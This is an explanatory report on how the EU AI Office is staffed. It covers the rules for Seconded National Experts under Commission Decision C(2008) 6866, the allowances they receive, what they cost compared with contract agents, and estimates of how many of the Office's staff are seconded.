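# Seconded National Experts and the Staffing of the EU AI Office

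## What is the EU AI Office, and what kinds of staff does it have?

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), that implements the EU's AI Act and enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. These models can do a wide range of tasks and can be built into many different products; the large language model behind ChatGPT is one example. Most of the Office's staff are permanent Commission civil servants or have a contract with the Commission. Others are Seconded National Experts (SNEs), specialists whose employer, a national administration or sometimes a university or research body, lends them to the Commission for a fixed period and keeps paying their salaries.

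### Legal status

The Commission created the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, some months before the AI Act entered into force, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). The Office is a directorate, or subdivision, of a Commission department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT). Unlike ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, it has neither its own legal personality nor a management board with a seat for every member state. Article 3 of the AI Act defines "AI Office" as a function of the Commission and treats any mention of the Office as a mention of the Commission, so the Commission imposes any fine that the Office prepares.

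The Office therefore has no employees of its own. Its contract staff are Commission staff, covered by the same EU laws on pay, grades and contract lengths as the rest of the Commission, and its seconded experts come under the Commission's general rules on secondment. Its money comes through the ordinary EU budget. In the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for contract agents to work on enforcement, DG CONNECT expected about 40 openings during 2027. These depended on the 2027 budget and on the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission kept the right to postpone or stop the hiring.

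Apart from any effect of secondment, pressure on the AI Office's enforcement could come from inside DG CONNECT, the department it belongs to, as well as from outside. The department's work is to "support, fund and regulate" digital technologies, according to the European Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology*. The Office has the same mixture of tasks on a smaller scale. Its director is responsible for the EU's strategy to get more businesses using AI as well as for implementing the AI Act.

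### The rules the Office enforces

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) bans a short list of AI practices and puts strict requirements on high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Every provider of such a model must document certain information and supply it to the authorities and to companies that build on the model. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training. Under Article 55, providers of the most advanced models, those that may pose "systemic risk" (a risk of large-scale harm), must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of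 systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to correct a fault or reduce a risk. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that the Commission can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, McNeil (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the Commission can cut a company off from the EU market in the most serious cases.

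The Office supervises some AI systems as well as general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. In July 2026 a package of amendments, the AI omnibus, clarified its supervisory role and expanded its powers, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), a notice from a civil-society project on digital policy. The Office supervises AI systems that run on a general-purpose model made by the same company, and AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most other AI systems, so member states also enforce the AI Act themselves. But only the Commission enforces the rules for GPAI models, so any national influence over that enforcement has to go through the Commission.

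### Units and leadership

The Office has six units and two advisers, according to the European Commission's official page, *European AI Office*. Four of the units have little to do with enforcing rules on companies. "Excellence in AI and Robotics" funds research and innovation. "AI Innovation and Policy Coordination" follows trends and investment, and "AI for Societal Good" works on uses such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis. The newest, "AI in Health and Life Science", was added after May 2025, when the Commission counted five units.

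The remaining two units, Regulation and Compliance (A2) and AI Safety (A3), do most of the enforcement. A2 is the main legal and administrative unit. A job advertisement for a team leader there says that the unit prepares implementing legislation and guidance, follows the work on technical standards, and enforces the GPAI rules together with A3 (European Commission, 2025). A2 also helps the director manage the Office's staff and money, and so helps choose the people who will enforce the rules. In summer 2026, the European Commission (2026) sought an administrative assistant for A2 whose tasks might include screening applications and organising interviews for enforcement jobs.

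Unit A3 supplies most of the technical knowledge. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that, at the Office's launch in 2024, the Commission asked A3 to identify systemic risks in AI models and possible ways to reduce them, while the compliance unit was to contribute to investigations and sanctions. That division was never strict and has become looser. The 2026 call for contract agents covers both units, and the Commission will place people according to their strengths and the Office's needs. The technologists among them will build tools and benchmarks for testing models, run the tests, and work with lawyers to investigate possible infringements. Shortly before enforcement began, over 40 of the Office's more than 140 staff worked in A3, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European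 Commission's AI Office*.

Lucilla Sioli, a Commission civil servant since 1997, directs the Office. Kilian Gross, who drafted the Commission's proposal for the AI Act with his team, was her deputy and the first head of A2. In November 2025 the Commission named him director for enabling and emerging technologies, according to MLex's *Kilian Gross named director for emerging digital technologies at EU Commission* (2025). By then he had worked at the Commission for more than 25 years. Both are career Commission officials, and neither came to the Office on secondment.

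The two posts closest to the science took much longer to fill. When the Commission named the first heads of unit in June 2024, it had nobody to run AI Safety and no lead scientific adviser, and Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) reported that no announcement was likely before the summer. The safety post stayed empty for about a year and a half, until Matthieu Delescluse, who has two decades of experience in digital policy, got it in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The search for a scientific adviser took even longer, which left a serious gap because the adviser leads the scientific side of all the Office's work on GPAI models, especially testing and evaluation. Euronews (2025) found the post still vacant in May 2025, just after the Commission missed its deadline for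 the code of practice meant to help GPAI providers comply with the Act.

On 31 July 2026, two days before its enforcement powers began, the Commission finally announced Alessandro Abate as the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. Abate is a professor of computer science at Oxford who works on the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* describes him as a professor in its department and says the appointment will contribute Oxford expertise to the Office's work. Neither the Commission nor the university gave the type of contract or said who pays his salary, so their announcements don't establish that he is on secondment. As this case shows, outsiders can learn little from a job title about the terms on which someone works in the Office.

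Some people advise the Office without belonging to its staff. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the enforcement work of the Office and the national authorities. The AI Board brings together representatives of the member states, and an Advisory Forum includes industry, start-ups, academia and civil society. These bodies give governments, universities and companies an open, official way to make their views known to the Office. Secondment differs because it brings people from other organisations to work within the Office itself.

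### The four kinds of staff

The Commission's core staff are its officials, permanent civil servants who have usually passed an open competition. They also get priority for many vacancies. For the team leader post in A2, the Commission first considered its own officials, officials of other EU institutions and people who had already passed a competition. It would turn to an outside candidate only if none of them was the best fit.

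The outside candidate would have become a temporary agent. The Commission hires temporary agents to fill a vacant post for a limited time or to do highly specialised work, and their jobs can be senior. This job involved supervising lawyers and technical experts, overseeing the drafting of legislation and representing the Office at high-level events.

Contract agents provide extra capacity in specialised fields where the Commission has too few officials, and they also do administrative or manual work. In the AI Office, they are closely involved in enforcement. The 2026 call is for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, who would test models, look for infringements, track what each company has been asked to supply and manage the case files.

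Unlike the other kinds of staff, seconded experts have no employment contract with the Commission. They remain employed by the body that lends them, known as the home employer. The Commission directs their daily work and pays most of them a subsistence allowance, a flat-rate sum for living costs that is not legally a salary.

| | Who employs them | Who pays the salary | How long they may stay | Who can apply |
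|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | The Commission | The Commission, from the EU budget | Permanently | EU citizens, usually through an open competition |
| Temporary agent | The Commission | The Commission, from the EU budget | One to three years, plus one extension of up to two years | EU citizens with a university degree, if no official or competition laureate is the best fit |
| Contract agent | The Commission | The Commission, from the EU budget | One year at first, six years at most | EU citizens who pass a selection test for contract staff |
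| Seconded expert | The home employer | The home employer; the Commission usually adds a subsistence allowance | A fixed period, normally four years at most | Staff of national administrations and sometimes of universities or research bodies, through their country's Permanent Representation (its diplomatic mission to the EU) |

The terms given here for temporary and contract agents come from the AI Office's own notices and can differ elsewhere in the EU institutions. For example, contract agents in EU agencies can sometimes get indefinite contracts.

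A contract agent in A3 is paid from the EU budget and pays tax on that salary to the EU. A seconded expert may have similar training and do similar work, but a ministry at home pays the expert's salary and will most likely provide the next job. If that ministry wants lenient treatment for a national AI company, or strict treatment for a foreign competitor, the expert has a personal reason to care what the ministry thinks, even if no one there ever gets in touch.

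It is far from obvious how much it matters for enforcement who pays the Office's staff. People on the Commission's payroll have had other employers too, and many of them will have to leave again. For its legal posts, the Commission accepts experience gained by "advising and/or representing entities subject to regulatory compliance", which could well mean work for the technology companies that the Office now supervises. A lawyer with that background may have a former client among those companies, and perhaps a future one. The Commission applies conflict-of-interest rules to these posts, and it would be odd to worry about a seconded expert's ties to a ministry but not about a lawyer's ties to a law firm. Still, the lawyer has left the firm, at least for now, while the seconded expert is still employed by the ministry.

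## How does a secondment work, and who pays for it?

Ministries lend staff to the AI Office under the European Commission's *Rules on the secondment to the Commission of national experts* (2008), usually known by their number, Decision C(2008) 6866. The rules predate the Office and cover every Commission department, so a specialist in large language models comes to Brussels on the same terms as a customs officer or a statistician.

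The rules have changed little since they took effect in January 2009. An unofficial English consolidation from 2010 includes an amendment from that year, but it has no legal force, and the authentic text is in French. The next amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 18.8.2014 amending the Commission Decision of 12 November 2008* (2014), added a training course of about a week and a half for national officials but did not change the rules on secondment. The Commission still applied the 2008 Decision when it advertised a post in the AI Office in December 2025, and cited it again in papers it sent to governments in July 2026.

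That AI Office post can illustrate the procedure. The European Commission's *Vacancy Notice for a Post of Seconded National Expert* (2025) advertises a place in unit A4, which coordinates policy on AI innovation. The expert would help carry out the EU's strategy for getting industry and public bodies to use AI, act as a contact point for member states and prepare material for the AI Board. The job has little to do with enforcement, but an expert lent to one of the enforcement units, A2 or A3, would come under the same Decision.

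### From vacancy notice to first day

DG CONNECT needs authorisation before it can take on seconded experts offered by a government. This comes through the Commission's yearly decision on how to share out staff and administrative money among its departments. The decision also covers experts who receive no allowances from the Commission.

Once a department has a place to fill, the Commission's personnel department sends the vacancy notice to the member states' Permanent Representations to the EU, which pass it on at home. For example, in July 2026 Lithuania's Permanent Representation forwarded 32 Commission vacancies to 13 Lithuanian ministries and the government's public management agency, with the covering letter *Dėl naujų darbo skelbimų persiuntimo* (2026). None of the 32 was in the AI Office, though one was for DG CONNECT's work on online platforms.

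Candidates cannot apply to the European Commission themselves. For the A4 post, it accepted only applications sent through a Permanent Representation or another agreed channel, and it disregarded any sent directly by a candidate or an employer. A government therefore has a chance to stop an application before the Commission sees it. Some governments have set up their own formal checks. Spanish candidates must send their papers to a national unit at least 48 hours before the Commission's deadline, according to the *Boletín UPE* (2026), a government bulletin of EU vacancies from the Unidad de presencia de españoles en las Instituciones de la UE. The unit that handles preselection checks the papers and may ask for more documents before Spain's Permanent Representation forwards the application. Candidates must meet the Commission's conditions and others that the Spanish cabinet set in 2019.

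The Commission itself asks for little paperwork at this stage. Candidates for the A4 post had to submit only a CV, in the standard European format and in English, French or German. They had nearly eleven weeks to apply, from 12 December to 25 February. The normal period is two months, which the Commission sometimes shortens to one.

The Decision calls for an "open and transparent" selection but leaves the details to the personnel department. A privacy statement that the Commission enclosed with the July 2026 vacancies, passed on by Lithuania's Permanent Representation to the EU, describes the usual steps. The personnel department checks candidates' eligibility and sends the eligible candidates' CVs to the unit with the vacancy. That unit and the department's human resources staff decide whom to consider, and a panel interviews candidates and records its assessment in an evaluation grid. Candidates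 do not have to pass a competition, as officials usually have, or a selection test, as contract agents do. The home government decides who may enter the selection, and the Commission unit chooses from those candidates.

Once the unit has chosen an expert, the head of the personnel department and the Permanent Representation authorise the secondment by exchanging letters. The letters set out how long it will last, where the expert is coming from and, if it applies, that the Commission will pay no allowances. Every extension needs a new exchange of letters. The expert's daily work is a matter between the expert and the Commission, but the secondment itself is an arrangement between the Commission and a government, and it continues only as long as both want it to.

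The home employer commits in writing to keep paying the expert's salary and to maintain the expert's status as a permanent official or contract employee. It also certifies that the salary will not fall during the secondment and that the expert will stay in the national social security system. Both the employer and the expert must confirm in writing that they know of no reason why the expert should not do the planned work.

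The expert starts on the first or sixteenth day of a month and normally works full time, under the Commission's rules on working hours and holidays. The expert assists the Commission's own staff and may not take a management post. If the employer asks, the Commission can grant up to two extra days of leave a year for visits to the home office. That is very little time to keep someone involved in a ministry's work, though the expert and the ministry can also talk by phone.

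### Conditions for the expert

Under the Decision, an expert must have worked for the home employer for at least 12 months before the secondment begins. A fixed-term contract is enough. The rule prevents a ministry from hiring a specialist and sending them straight to Brussels, but a ministry that plans a year ahead can still recruit someone with a secondment in mind.

The expert also needs at least three years' experience in administrative, legal, scientific, technical, advisory or supervisory work, at the level of the Commission's administrators, the grade group for policy officers, lawyers and scientists. For highly specialised jobs, the Decision also accepts experience at the level of the Commission's assistants, but the A4 notice did not offer that option. A researcher or lawyer in their late twenties could qualify, so a unit that wants deeper expertise has to ask for it in the job description.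 For A4, the Commission wanted a "good understanding" of AI technology and its market, and knowledge of digital policy and public-sector procurement, but did not ask for experience of building or testing AI models.

An expert from a member state needs a thorough knowledge of one EU language and enough of a second to do the job. The Decision opens secondments to citizens of EU countries, of the four countries in the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), and of candidate countries that have opened accession talks and signed an agreement on secondments. The head of personnel can make exceptions. Individual vacancies are often more restrictive. The A4 post was open to member states only, and of the 32 vacancies sent to Lithuania in July 2026, only two were open to any EFTA country.

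The expert's employer must also qualify. It normally has to be a public administration or an intergovernmental organisation, though some universities and research bodies can qualify as exceptions.

### How long an expert can stay

A first secondment lasts between six months and two years. The Commission can renew it more than once, up to a total of four years. After that, the head of personnel can allow up to two more years in exceptional cases, if the department asks and shows that it needs the person.

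The A4 post was for 24 months, like 28 of the 32 vacancies sent to Lithuania. The other four were for 12 months. An expert who started in June 2026 would finish in June 2028, in June 2030 after the normal renewals, or in June 2032 at the latest with an exceptional extension. A contract agent in the AI Office can also stay for six years, but doesn't need an exception to do so.

An expert who has used up the four years must wait at least six years before a new secondment to the Commission, so one who left in June 2030 could not be seconded again until June 2036. The wait does not apply if the earlier secondments totalled less than four years. Someone who stayed for two years could come back sooner for the remaining two, again with a possible extension. Time spent at the Commission as a trainee from a national administration in the previous six years counts towards the six-year maximum.

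The waiting period blocks only a second secondment, so the Commission can still employ the expert. Under the Decision, if the Commission gives an expert an employment contract at the end of a secondment, the length of that contract is taken into account in calculating the six years. A unit that wants to keep a good expert can therefore encourage that person to apply for a job as a contract or temporary agent. If it has no such job to offer, it loses what the expert has learned, even if the case the expert was working on is still open.

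### How a secondment ends early

Under Article 10 of the Decision, either the Commission or the home employer can end the secondment with three months' notice, without giving a reason. The expert can leave early only if both agree.

In exceptional circumstances a secondment can end without any notice, in three ways:

- The employer can recall the expert at once if its "essential interests" require it.
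- The Commission and the employer can jointly release an expert who asks to leave for personal or professional reasons.
- The Commission can end the secondment if the expert or the employer has broken the rules. It can do the same if the expert loses the job at home or if the terms of that job change.

The Decision does not define "essential interests". A ministry that needed its only AI specialist for a crisis at home could presumably rely on this rule, and the Commission has no veto. If a seconded expert runs the technical tests in a long AI Office investigation, the unit could lose that person within three months, or immediately, for reasons unconnected with the case. Contract agents can resign too, but they have no outside employer who can recall them.

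The expert or the employer can ask in writing to suspend a secondment, and the Commission may allow this if the employer agrees. The Commission pays no subsistence allowance during the suspension, and the time does not count towards the four years.

Before a secondment ends in the normal way, the expert completes an evaluation of it for the personnel department. The expert then returns to the home employer, which must maintain the employment relationship throughout the secondment. The Decision does not guarantee the expert the same job or a better one. That depends on national law and on the employer, which may have given the old job to somebody else.

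### What the Commission pays the expert

Most seconded experts receive a subsistence allowance with a daily and a monthly part. Neither part depends on the expert's salary, seniority or actual rent.

The daily allowance is by far the larger of the two, and it covers every day of the week, including weekends, holidays and leave. The monthly allowance rises with the distance between Brussels and the place where the expert worked before. In 2009 the daily rate was €119.39, and an expert from more than 500 but not more than 800 km away received €221.71 a month on top. For a month of 30 days this came to:

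30 × €119.39 + €221.71 = €3,803.41

The rates rise automatically whenever the EU adjusts its officials' pay. According to the European Commission's *Adjustment allowances* (2025), an email to national contacts just before Christmas, they went up by 3 percent on 1 January 2026. The daily rate became €180.65 and the monthly rate for the same distance €335.47. Cedefop's *Adjustment of subsistence allowances for SNEs*, a note from the EU's agency for vocational training, gives the same figures. The sum is now:

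30 × €180.65 + €335.47 = €5,754.97

That is 51 percent more than in 2009. Over a full year, the two allowances come to almost €70,000.

| Distance from Brussels | Monthly allowance, 2009 | Monthly allowance, 2026 | Both allowances for 30 days, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 150 km | €0 | €0 | €5,419.50 |
| Over 150 km | €76.74 | €116.11 | €5,535.61 |
| Over 300 km | €136.42 | €206.42 | €5,625.92 |
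| Over 500 km | €221.71 | €335.47 | €5,754.97 |
| Over 800 km | €358.14 | €541.91 | €5,961.41 |
| Over 1,300 km | €562.80 | €851.57 | €6,271.07 |
| Over 2,000 km | €673.67 | €1,019.33 | €6,438.83 |

The Commission grants this money on the same conditions as the expatriation allowance for its officials, which is meant for people who have moved to the country to work. A Belgian civil servant who already lives in Brussels would normally not receive it. The monthly allowance has a similar safeguard. If the expert was already living somewhere other than the employer's home city six months before the secondment, the Commission measures the distance to the place of secondment from whichever of the two is nearer.

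The Commission pays the first 75 days' allowances in advance as a lump sum, which helps with a deposit and the first months' rent. At the 2026 daily rate, this comes to more than €13,500, and an expert who leaves within the 75 days has to return the allowances for the remaining days. The Commission also pays for travel to Brussels and back home, and insures the expert against accidents. The allowances continue during maternity leave, but stop if sick leave lasts longer than three months or the time the expert has worked there, whichever is longer.

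Some employers pay their own allowance to staff they send abroad. The expert must report any such payment, and the Commission subtracts it from what it pays. If a ministry gave the expert in the worked example €1,000 a month towards living in Brussels, the Commission would pay €4,754.97 in a 30-day month instead of €5,754.97, and the expert's total would stay the same. The employer can ask the Commission to waive the deduction, but the Commission can refuse. This rule makes it harder for a rich government to outbid others by topping up its experts' income, at least openly and without the Commission's consent.

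### Cost-free secondment

The Commission can also take experts without paying them an allowance. It calls them "cost-free", though this is true only for the EU budget. The home employer pays the salary as usual, and either the employer or the expert pays for living in Brussels. The Commission still covers work expenses, such as official trips.

These secondments are normally part of an agreement or exchange programme between the Commission and a public administration or intergovernmental organisation. Outside such programmes, the head of personnel can authorise them individually, considering where the expert comes from, which department wants them, the work to be done and the balance between countries.

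The share of secondments that are cost-free varies from one batch of vacancies to the next. Only 4 of the 32 vacancies sent to Lithuania in July 2026 were cost-free. In the bulletin from the Unidad de presencia de españoles en las Instituciones de la UE, 22 of the 48 Commission vacancies with a 27 July deadline were cost-free, including 8 in a single directorate of the tax and customs department. The A4 post in the AI Office came with allowances.

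A department short of money has reason to like cost-free experts, but only some employers can afford to send them. A ministry would have to spend about €70,000 a year on top of salary to give an expert from more than 500 km away the same support that the Commission offers. If the AI Office filled many posts this way, it would be choosing from the staff of governments with money to spare, or from people who can live in Brussels on their ordinary salary.

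### Is a seconded expert cheaper for the EU?

Seconded national experts cost the Commission much less than officials, because their employers still pay their salaries. They are probably no cheaper than contract agents.

The best figures for the AI Office come from the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the 2026 amendments of the AI Act. The Commission attached an estimate of the staff the Office would need for its new tasks. Five officials would cost €940,000 a year, or €188,000 each. Another 48 people (43 contract agents and 5 seconded experts) would cost €4.858 million in 2027, an average of about €101,000 each.

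The Commission did not give a separate figure for a seconded expert, but it can be estimated from the totals. The cost of an official is a whole number of thousands of euros. If the other two rates are too, very few combinations add up to €4.858 million. One is €101,000 for a contract agent and €103,000 for a seconded expert. The nearest alternatives put the expert at €60,000, which would not cover a year of daily allowances, or at €146,000, which is more than twice the allowances of an expert from 500 km away. The €103,000 figure is much more plausible because it would cover about €70,000 in allowances and leave the rest for expenses such as travel, office space and IT.

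| Kind of staff | Yearly cost to the EU budget | What the home employer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Official | €188,000 | Nothing |
| Contract agent | About €101,000 | Nothing |
| Seconded expert with allowances | About €103,000 (inferred from the totals) | Salary, social security and pension |
| Cost-free seconded expert | No allowances; only overheads and work expenses | Salary, social security and pension, and sometimes living costs |

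The contract agents and seconded experts in this estimate would also draw on the same funds, the administrative part of the Digital Europe Programme, which funds digital technology. If the inferred figure is right, DG CONNECT can hire roughly one fewer contract agent for each expert it takes on with allowances. It would therefore choose an expert for their knowledge, or because a suitable contract agent is hard to find, rather than to save money.

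For European taxpayers as a whole, secondment may be the more expensive option. If a specialist costs a ministry €70,000 a year in salary and contributions, and the EU budget contributes the other €103,000, the public pays €173,000 for one person's work in the AI Office. That is not far below the cost of an official and much more than that of a contract agent. However, the ministry also gets back an employee who has learned how the Commission works and whom to call there, which this comparison leaves out. That exchange of experience is one of the scheme's purposes under the Decision.

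### What the home employer gives up

The employer pays the expert's full salary throughout the secondment, and the Commission does not reimburse any of it. The allowances go to the expert. To cover the expert's work, the employer can hire a replacement and pay two salaries, or spread the work among colleagues. It also remains responsible for the expert's pension and social security, and has to hold a position open for someone who may not return for four years.

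Lending an expert is harder for some administrations than for others. A large ministry with thirty people working on AI can lend one with little disruption, but a small one with three loses a third of its expertise while it has to enforce its own share of the AI Act. The Commission acknowledged in the Digital Omnibus that member states have trouble finding specialists for their authorities. The administrations with the greatest shortage are the least able to lend staff, even if they would gain a great deal from having someone inside the AI Office.

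National income probably matters less for an ordinary secondment than one might expect. Salaries are lower in poorer countries, so the payroll cost of lending an expert is lower too. The allowance is a flat rate, which makes secondment most attractive to the experts who earn least at home. The Commission's €5,755 a month raises the total income of someone earning €1,500 almost fivefold, but only about doubles that of someone earning €5,000. A poorer ministry may therefore have plenty of volunteers, but it may worry that they will look for permanent jobs in Brussels and never come back.

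The disadvantage is much clearer with cost-free posts, because rent in Brussels is the same for everyone. A living allowance of €70,000 a year would be nearly four times the annual salary of the expert on €1,500 a month. Few administrations that pay salaries this low could justify the expense.

Judging by how the costs are divided, poorer or smaller administrations lend fewer people, but a count by country could prove this wrong. The Decision requires the Commission to aim for a balance between countries when it plans secondments, and the personnel department must step in if the mix of countries among a department's experts becomes seriously unbalanced. It can advertise again or favour a candidate from a country with few experts, but it cannot force a government to lend anyone.

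## How much of the AI Office was staffed through secondment?

Seconded experts probably make up about a tenth of the AI Office's staff, and very likely less than a fifth. The Commission has tried to recruit many more contract agents than seconded experts. No one appears to have published a count of the seconded experts, so their share can only be estimated from job advertisements, staffing plans and total headcounts. An advertisement shows only that the Commission wanted an expert. Governments may not have offered anyone suitable, and an expert who came may have left after a year.

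### Recruitment in 2024

In early 2024 the Commission told national diplomats that the new Office would need about 100 people. It planned to transfer 20 from within the Commission and attract the other 80 from elsewhere. Kroet reported the plan from minutes of the meeting in the Euronews article *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*, but did not break down the 80 by type of contract.

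Several governments were uneasy, mostly about money. The Commission wanted to pay for the Office by moving funds within the Digital Europe Programme, which also supports cybersecurity and supercomputing projects. Denmark, Finland and Sweden, among others, asked how it would redistribute the money and wanted reassurance that the Office would have enough staff. The Commission replied that it was not counting on extra financing from the EU's long-term budget, which runs to 2027. France objected to the timing, because the EU had not yet formally agreed the AI Act. None of the complaints Kroet reported was about secondment.

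The Commission began by recruiting contract agents. In March 2024 it invited AI technology specialists to apply by 27 March for jobs overseeing general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Candidates needed a master's degree in a technical subject and at least a year's technical experience, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide to the Act run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. The first contract was for one year, and the Commission expected to hold interviews from late spring to autumn.

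It turned to national governments two months later. In a letter of 14 May, the European Commission (2024) asked the member states' ambassadors to the EU for 20 national experts:

- 6 technology specialists
- 7 legal officers
- 7 specialists in digital policy and regulation

The secondments were for one year, extendable up to four years, and all 20 came with allowances. Governments had until 25 July to submit applications. In one of the accompanying notices, for a policy specialist, the European Commission listed Kilian Gross, then head of A2, as the contact and the third quarter of 2024 as the starting date. That left little more than two months after the deadline to interview candidates, exchange letters with their governments and bring them to Brussels, so some experts probably started later.

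If these 20 posts belonged to the original plan, secondment was meant to supply a quarter of the 80 outsiders and a fifth of the whole Office. No later plan relied on secondment nearly as much. The Commission seems to have wanted mainly lawyers and policy specialists from governments, which already employ such people. Those jobs made up 14 of the 20 seconded posts, and the Commission had just advertised contract jobs for technologists.

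It is less clear how many of the 20 arrived. The best clue is in Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, which reports that 27 technology specialists were recruited in two rounds, in March and July 2024. The March round must be the call for contract agents. The July round could be the secondment call, which closed that month. If so, at most 6 of the 27 were seconded and at least 21 were contract agents, unless the Commission took more technologists than it had asked for. But if July was a second round for contract agents, all 27 may have been on contracts.

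Seconded experts may also have come to the Office with the units it took over. In October 2022, more than a year before the Office existed, the European Commission (2022) advertised a two-year secondment in unit A2, which Gross already led. An expert who started as planned in early 2023 could stay until early 2027 with the normal renewals.

### Later calls

In December 2024 the European Commission began looking for legal and policy officers for all five of the Office's units at the time. It invited candidates to express their interest directly by 15 January 2025. Seconded experts must apply through their governments, so these jobs were almost certainly for the Commission's own contract staff. Seven months earlier, the Commission had asked governments for 14 lawyers and policy specialists through diplomatic channels, where outside observers could easily miss the request. A contributor to the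 European Business Review called the December call the Office's first for legal and policy talent and complained that nobody knew how many posts the Commission would fill.

Only one secondment post in the Office is known from the end of 2025, and the European Commission advertised it twice. The first notice, for a post in the innovation policy unit (A4), set a deadline of 25 November 2025 and a start in the first quarter of 2026. On 12 December the Commission advertised the post again under the same post number, 469249, and moved the start to the second quarter. Presumably the first notice did not produce an expert.

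In 2026 the Office seems to have almost stopped advertising for seconded experts. The Commission regularly sends governments a list of secondment vacancies in all its departments. The February list (European Commission, 2026) had 36 entries, the April list had 45 and the May list had 26. No entry in these lists or the July list was for the AI Office. All four lists included an open call for the teams in DG CONNECT that enforce the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, and the call in the July list was still open when the AI Office's new powers took effect. DG CONNECT was therefore willing to take on seconded experts, but it was seeking them for its other teams.

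The lists do not cover every month, and the Commission can extend existing secondments or arrange cost-free ones without publishing a vacancy. Still, the lists contrast sharply with its search for contract agents. In July 2026 it advertised about 40 jobs in the enforcement units, A2 and A3, to fill during 2027, all for contract agents.

### How many people work in the Office?

Calculating the seconded share also requires the total number of staff. Published totals range from 36 to about 165, mostly because they count different things.

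| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | About 100 | Staff the Commission planned to have |
| May 2024 | More than 140 | Staff the Commission planned to have |
| Mid-2025 | More than 100 | "Experts" in the whole Office |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Staff of the whole Office |
| Mid-2026 | More than 140 | Staff of the whole Office, over 40 of them in AI Safety |
| July 2026 | 36 | Staff of one unit |
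| August 2026 | 71 | Staff of A2 and A3 together |
| After August 2026 | About 165 | An older staff figure plus jobs planned for 2027 |

The Commission was slow to reach its own staffing target. In May 2024 it said that the Office would employ more than 140 people, the Law Society of Ireland reported. A year after the launch, *The European AI Office*, a page on the EU's open data portal (data.europa.eu), described a team of "more than 100 experts". By autumn 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff, according to Transformer, and the Commission wanted to add another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to about 160.

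The European Commission confirmed the figure of 140 only in mid-2026. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, had asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, replied that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI Safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reported no breakdown by type of contract. The Commission still gave the older figure of more than 125 on its official page about the Office after May 2026.

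The figure of 71 comes from *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, an article in the Cypriot newspaper Politis. It covers A2 and A3 together, so about half of the Office worked in the two enforcement units when the new powers began.

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts only the unit that evaluates models, presumably A3, though the headline could be read as giving the size of the whole Office. The figure is slightly lower than Virkkunen's "over 40" for AI Safety. People may have left between the two counts, or one may include staff that the other leaves out.

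The figure of about 165 is a forecast. Forkast reached it by treating the roughly 40 jobs advertised in July as an addition to the existing staff, and the sum works only with the older total:

125 + 40 = 165

Starting from 140 would give 180, if the Commission fills every post and nobody leaves. Neither number describes the Office in 2026.

### The Digital Omnibus staffing table

The Digital Omnibus of 2025 contains the most detailed published plan for the Office's staff. In it, the European Commission estimated that the Office would need 53 full-time equivalents (FTEs) for its new tasks, each equal to one person working full time for a year. These would be 5 officials, 43 contract agents and 5 seconded experts.

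Not all 53 would be new to the Office. The Commission planned to move 15 people from other work and recruit the remaining 38. The 15 were:

- 5 officials
- 5 contract agents with legal and procedural experience
- 3 contract agents to set up and run a sandbox, a supervised environment where companies can test AI systems before selling them
- 2 people with IT and administrative skills, whose type of contract the Commission did not give

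The last two must be either contract agents or seconded experts, because all five officials are already in the list. This leaves only a small uncertainty about the new posts:

| | Total | Moved from other work | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Contract agents | 43 | 8 to 10 | 33 to 35 |
| Seconded experts | 5 | 0 to 2 | 3 to 5 |
| All staff | 53 | 15 | 38 |

The two IT and administrative workers are probably contract agents, who often do this kind of job. If so, the Commission would be recruiting all five seconded experts and 33 contract agents, or between six and seven contract agents for every seconded expert.

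The figure of 38 new posts is more reliable than 53 because the Commission explained where the other 15 staff would come from. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* gave the number as 53, which includes the 15 people already in the Office. In a budget footnote, the Commission also called all 48 contract agents and seconded experts "additional", although it planned to find 10 of them among existing staff.

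Seconded experts account for 9 percent of the planned total:

5 ÷ 53 = 9.4 percent

This percentage is what the Commission wanted for one set of new tasks, mainly supervising certain AI systems. It might have chosen a different mix for the GPAI rules, which need more people who can test models. The Commission budgeted for six months of the extra staff in 2026, so the five experts should have been arriving around mid-year, but the vacancy lists from February, April, May and July contain no posts for them.

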